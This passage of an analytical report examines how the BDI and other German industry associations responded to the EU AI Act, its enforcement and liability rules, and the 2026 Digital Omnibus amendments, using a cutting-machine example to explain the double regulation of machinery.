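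Three days later Bitkom was much gloomier. In *Umsetzung des AI Acts entscheidet über Europas Chancen bei KI* (2024), Susanne Dehmel, a member of its management, said that the Act in its present form would hardly create more legal certainty. Bitkom's earlier statement had also made certainty depend on implementation, but it had been more hopeful. Dehmel feared that Germany would use its powers to intervene in the market to the limit, as she thought it had under the EU's data protection law. Bitkom also warned that start-ups could not cope with 27 national interpretations, and said government support for smaller firms had to grow considerably. The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) had raised a similar worry on 23 January, when it urged the German authorities not to apply the Act more strictly than other countries.

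On the day of the vote, Bitkom's Dehmel also complained that some of the Act's requirements duplicated or contradicted existing rules for medical devices and machinery. The BDI had already objected to such double regulation. Web searches found no BDI statement on either the coalition's agreement of 30 January or the vote of 2 February.

The BDI commented on the Act while the coalition was still undecided. At its annual press conference on 16 January, its president, Siegfried Russwurm, called events in Brussels irritating, "to put it cautiously". In *BDI-Pressekonferenz zum Jahresauftakt*, Russwurm (2024) complained that the EU had announced an agreement on the AI Act before anything existed in writing. The text became public six days later. His prepared speech contains no objection to the Act's contents and does not mention high-risk systems or foundation models.

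The BDI's press release on the same event, *Economic standstill in Germany, gap to global economy widening* (2024), goes further. It reports that Russwurm "sharply criticized" both the AI Act and the plans for a European supply chain law, but gives no reasons for his criticism of the AI Act. He may have departed from his manuscript, which carries the usual note that the spoken word prevails. Either way, the release shows that the BDI wanted the public to know it was unhappy with the Act, but not what it wanted the government to do about it.

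In the statements that searches found, the BDI did not ask the government to approve the AI Act, reject it or renegotiate it. In the speech, Russwurm urged the government to bring a strong voice of reason into the negotiations, to avoid false compromises and "if need be also to say NO". He had mentioned the AI Act moments before, but he appears to have meant the supply chain directive, a planned law that would make large companies responsible for human rights and environmental harm among their suppliers. He had just said that "this law" would fail in its aim and cause serious damage, and he introduced his appeal with "therefore". Table.Media's *BDI* (2024) also took the "no" to refer to the directive. The BDI may have made a request about the AI Act privately, or in a statement that the searches missed, so its silence after the vote is not evidence of support or opposition.

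By contrast, the BDI openly opposed the supply chain directive. Russwurm said that the people who drafted it had completely unrealistic ideas and would burden companies with duties they could not fulfil, and he asked why companies should manage something at which governments fail. The lack of a published text does not explain the difference, because he also complained that the directive's text was unpublished and condemned its contents anyway. The German government also treated the two laws differently. The FDP continued to oppose the directive, the coalition did not agree on a position, and Germany abstained when the ambassadors voted in March 2024. A weakened version still passed because enough other states supported it.

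## The BDI's view of the adopted regulation

The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, and the Council followed on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, although most of its duties were to apply only two or three years later. On 29 July the BDI sent the Chancellery, three ministries and members of the Bundestag an eight-page paper on how Germany should enforce the Act. In its 2024 papers on enforcement and liability, the BDI treated the Act as settled, but from October 2025 it also asked the EU to change it.

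### Supervision and liability

The July paper also covered the Data Act, an EU law on access to data from connected products. In the Lobbyregister's *Nationale Durchführung von AI-Act und Data Act* (2024), the BDI summarised the paper as a call for harmonised, lean and user-oriented enforcement. It added that the two laws would have their intended effect on innovation only if Germany enforced them well. This was friendlier than its 2023 warnings, though the BDI was writing to the ministries that would draft the supervision rules.

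In December 2024 the BDI used the Act to argue against another law, a directive the Commission had proposed in 2022 to help people claim compensation for damage caused by AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's breach of duty had led to the AI's harmful output. The BDI's *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie* called for an end to the negotiations. It argued that the AI Act's documentation and risk management duties, together with the new Product Liability Directive, would already make it much easier for claimants to obtain information and win their cases. The BDI wanted the EU to apply those laws first and see whether any gap remained. It also complained in the paper that the Act's duties and many open questions would mean high costs for developers and providers.

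The BDI's best point was that the proposed presumption would also have covered AI that is not high-risk, so developers of such systems might have followed the strict high-risk rules as a precaution. Here the BDI was defending the Act's risk categories against a proposed law that would have made them less distinct. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

Each member state has to name the authorities that enforce the Act. The German government's draft implementing law gave the main role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as energy and telecommunications. The BDI accepted this as a pragmatic short-term choice in its comments of 10 October 2025, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU)2024/1689*. In the medium term it wanted a new digital regulator under the digital ministry.

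The BDI welcomed the plan to leave AI in regulated products to the authorities that already supervise those products. It wanted this written into the law for cars, where a radar sensor can fall under two sets of product rules. For uses that affect fundamental rights, it preferred the draft's independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur to the data protection authorities, which it said had no experience of product regulation and had not been friendly to innovation. It also asked for a body to settle disputes over interpretation and a guarantee that German companies would not face stricter checks than competitors elsewhere in the EU.

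One of the BDI's objections was to the power of authorities to classify a system as high-risk against the manufacturer's own assessment. This objection was aimed at the wrong law, because for the uses listed in Annex III the power comes from Article 80 of the AI Act, and Germany could not have removed it. Without this power, nobody could correct a provider that wrongly exempted its own system.

### Double regulation in one machine

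One example is a cutting machine that needs outside certification because of its blades. A camera monitors the work area, and AI stops the blades when it recognises a hand. The manufacturer sells the whole machine under its own name.

Under the 2024 text, this AI is high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine that needs outside certification. The manufacturer must therefore meet two sets of requirements. Machinery law requires it to assess the machine's dangers, reduce them and document the result. The AI Act adds rules on data, so the training images should include gloved hands if operators wear gloves. The system must also log events, allow human oversight, be accurate enough for its purpose and resist tampering. The manufacturer needs a quality management system and, after the sale, must monitor the AI and report serious incidents.

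The AI Act's requirements only partly duplicate those of machinery law. Both laws require a risk assessment, technical documentation and instructions for use, and Article 8 of the AI Act lets the manufacturer combine them. Machinery law has no comparable rules on the quality of training data.

Under Article 43, the manufacturer follows the procedure in machinery law and the AI requirements become part of that assessment, so the machine doesn't need two certificates. But the assessing body must be competent in AI as well as machinery, and the BDI warned in February 2026 that such bodies were already working at capacity. Under the original deadline of 2 August 2027, manufacturers would also have had to reconcile existing machinery standards with unfinished AI standards.

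The Act applies to cars and aircraft mostly through their own approval rules, in which the Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account. The laws covering cars and aircraft are in Section B of Annex I, while the law on machinery was in Section A. The BDI wanted to merge the two sections and use the Section B method for all products.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. In its paper of 23 February 2026, the BDI welcomed several parts of the proposal, including relief for companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized and a regulatory sandbox run at EU level. It also supported wider permission to process sensitive data to detect bias.

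The BDI's main request was to delay all high-risk duties and the related fines by 24 months. It expected companies to depend on up to 35 harmonised standards, which are technical norms they can follow to show compliance. It said that putting even one standard into practice usually takes at least 12 months, but that the Commission's plan could leave only six months between the completion of the standards and the start of the duties for Annex III systems. It also wanted the new dates set in a separate law that could be passed faster, because it thought the ordinary procedure could not finish before August 2026.

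That forecast was too pessimistic. The institutions agreed on 7 May, and Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. It includes some of the changes the BDI requested and leaves out others.

| What the BDI wanted in February 2026 | What the amending regulation provides | Outcome |
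|---|---|---|
| Fixed new dates, not a delay that the Commission can trigger | Fixed dates | Met |
| 24 more months for all high-risk duties | 16 months for Annex III uses, until 2 December 2027; 12 for AI in products, until 2 August 2028 | Partly met |
| Section B treatment for all products | Machinery moves to Section B; 11 other product laws stay in Section A | Partly met |
| No registration for listed uses that are exempt from high-risk status | Registration stays, with less information | Partly met |
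| 12 more months for marking AI-generated content and disclosing it | Four months, for marking only, and only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Largely refused |
| An article stating that the exemption for older systems covers a whole type or model | This explanation appears only in a recital | Refused |
| No technology-based codes for the bodies that certify AI | A new annex lists such codes | Refused |

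The BDI also asked the EU to delete the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, and its case was again weak. It wrote that providers must carry out the assessment, but the duty falls on certain deployers. It also called the assessment practically the same as the one that data protection law requires. The data protection assessment covers only the processing of personal data, and Article 27 already lets deployers build on it.

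The BDI also wanted hospital software for managing beds, billing and stock excluded from the high-risk category. It feared that authorities might treat bed management software as high-risk, and argued that such administrative systems create no material risk to fundamental rights. That is plausible for billing and stock control but less so for beds, because in a full hospital their allocation can determine who gets treatment first.

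During the final negotiations the BDI focused on machinery. Holger Lösch, its deputy director general, said in a BDI press release that applications already covered by machinery law should be excluded from the AI Act, "without a parallel, second AI Act testing and documentation regime". The negotiators agreed to most of this, but the high-risk requirements remain in another form.

The AI that stops the blades is still high-risk under the amended law. The European Union's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026) rewrote Article 2(2), which still applies the classification rule in Article 6(1) to machinery. The manufacturer's duties, however, will move to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add requirements there that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logging, oversight and accuracy. It must also carry over the rules on quality management, monitoring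 and incident reports. The manufacturer will then follow one law and one assessment procedure. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028, and until AI standards exist under machinery law, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component, though less than the BDI wanted in 2023. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger. Software that predicts bearing wear to plan maintenance would not meet this test, but it could remain high-risk because the definition still covers components whose failure is dangerous.

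*AI Act Omnibus*, the BDI's assessment of the May agreement, praised the new dates for bringing "a greater degree of realism" and giving companies certainty for planning. It said that AI covered by the Machinery Regulation "will no longer be automatically classified as high-risk". This is misleading because the classification was never automatic. It required both a safety component and outside assessment, and it still applies to machines that meet these conditions. The BDI was more careful about the benefits, saying that many sectors still faced overlapping requirements and that the actual relief would depend on how the EU specified and applied the new provisions. Eurogip, a French occupational safety organisation, similarly concluded that the aim for machinery is to reorganise the duties without removing them.

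Other associations also welcomed the result for machinery but wanted more elsewhere. Bitkom's *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026) called the deal a good signal for industrial AI but said it fell short of what was possible and necessary. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by the European digital industry's association, objected that medical devices had been left out. Their makers may still get some relief, because the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to limit AI Act duties where product law already offers equivalent protection.

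A news search found no BDI statement from autumn 2026 on the AI Act. Rhein-Zeitung's *Industrie drängt auf Tempo bei Reformen* (2026) reports that on 24 November the BDI called for faster reforms as industry makes more use of AI.

### Does the Act hamper innovation?

Parliament and the Council accepted part of the BDI's argument about costs, though they gave no figures. In recital 2 of the amending regulation, they acknowledged that late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". In recital 40, they warned that implementation costs could rise significantly if the original date remained.

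The complaint in both passages is about the late standards, not the regulation's duties. Without a standard, the manufacturer of the cutting machine has to work out for itself how accurate the hand detection must be, and may have to repeat its tests when the standard appears. If the standards had arrived on time, it would have avoided this expense but would still have had to pay for checking the training data and keeping logs.

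The European Union also traced some problems to the Act's own rules. Article 4 had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. In the new regulation, the EU acknowledges that this created an additional burden, particularly for smaller firms, and now asks companies only to support such learning. It also concedes that the old definition of a safety component was unclear and could have made too many systems high-risk. When a definition is unclear, even companies that turn out to be exempt have to pay for legal advice to find out.

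Late standards are a good reason to extend deadlines, but not to remove a duty or move it to another law. To justify those changes, the BDI would have to show that the duty repeats existing requirements or costs more than the protection is worth. Its February paper makes a reasonable case that the Act duplicates existing requirements for machinery, but it contains no estimate of the Act's costs.

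DIGITALEUROPE said that the change for machinery would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year. This is an upper estimate from an association that had campaigned for the change. It is also a forecast, since the high-risk duties had never applied to machinery and the Commission still has to write their replacements. If the new rules closely follow the AI Act, manufacturers will save on duplicate paperwork but still have to do most of the work on the AI itself.

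Company surveys show little evidence that the Act has stopped businesses from adopting AI. Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (September 2026) reported that 57% of companies used AI, almost three times the share two years earlier. Bitkom had itself lobbied for looser rules, so it had no obvious interest in making the Act look harmless. But adoption might have grown even faster without the Act, and much of the growth may have come from office software that is not high-risk. The figure is also weak evidence of whether companies in Germany develop new AI products.

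The survey cannot settle the question for high-risk systems, which matter most to the BDI, because the main obligations for them do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, researchers can measure only what companies spend preparing for these obligations and which projects they abandon in anticipation of them.

Consumer advocates feared that the May agreement would reduce protection, according to Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026). Parts of the amending regulation support their case. Recital 37 describes the AI Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it, because the Act addresses dangers specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. Recital 42, however, justifies the special treatment of machinery on the grounds that the two laws might overlap. These statements can both be true, since the laws share some procedures but address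 different risks, but only the shared procedures justify simplification.

The delay also gives companies more time to launch systems that can stay exempt from the new duties. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting those duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Recruitment software launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, although frequent updates would make this less likely. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The 24 months that the BDI requested would have given companies until August 2028 to launch exempt recruitment software, eight months longer than the EU allowed.
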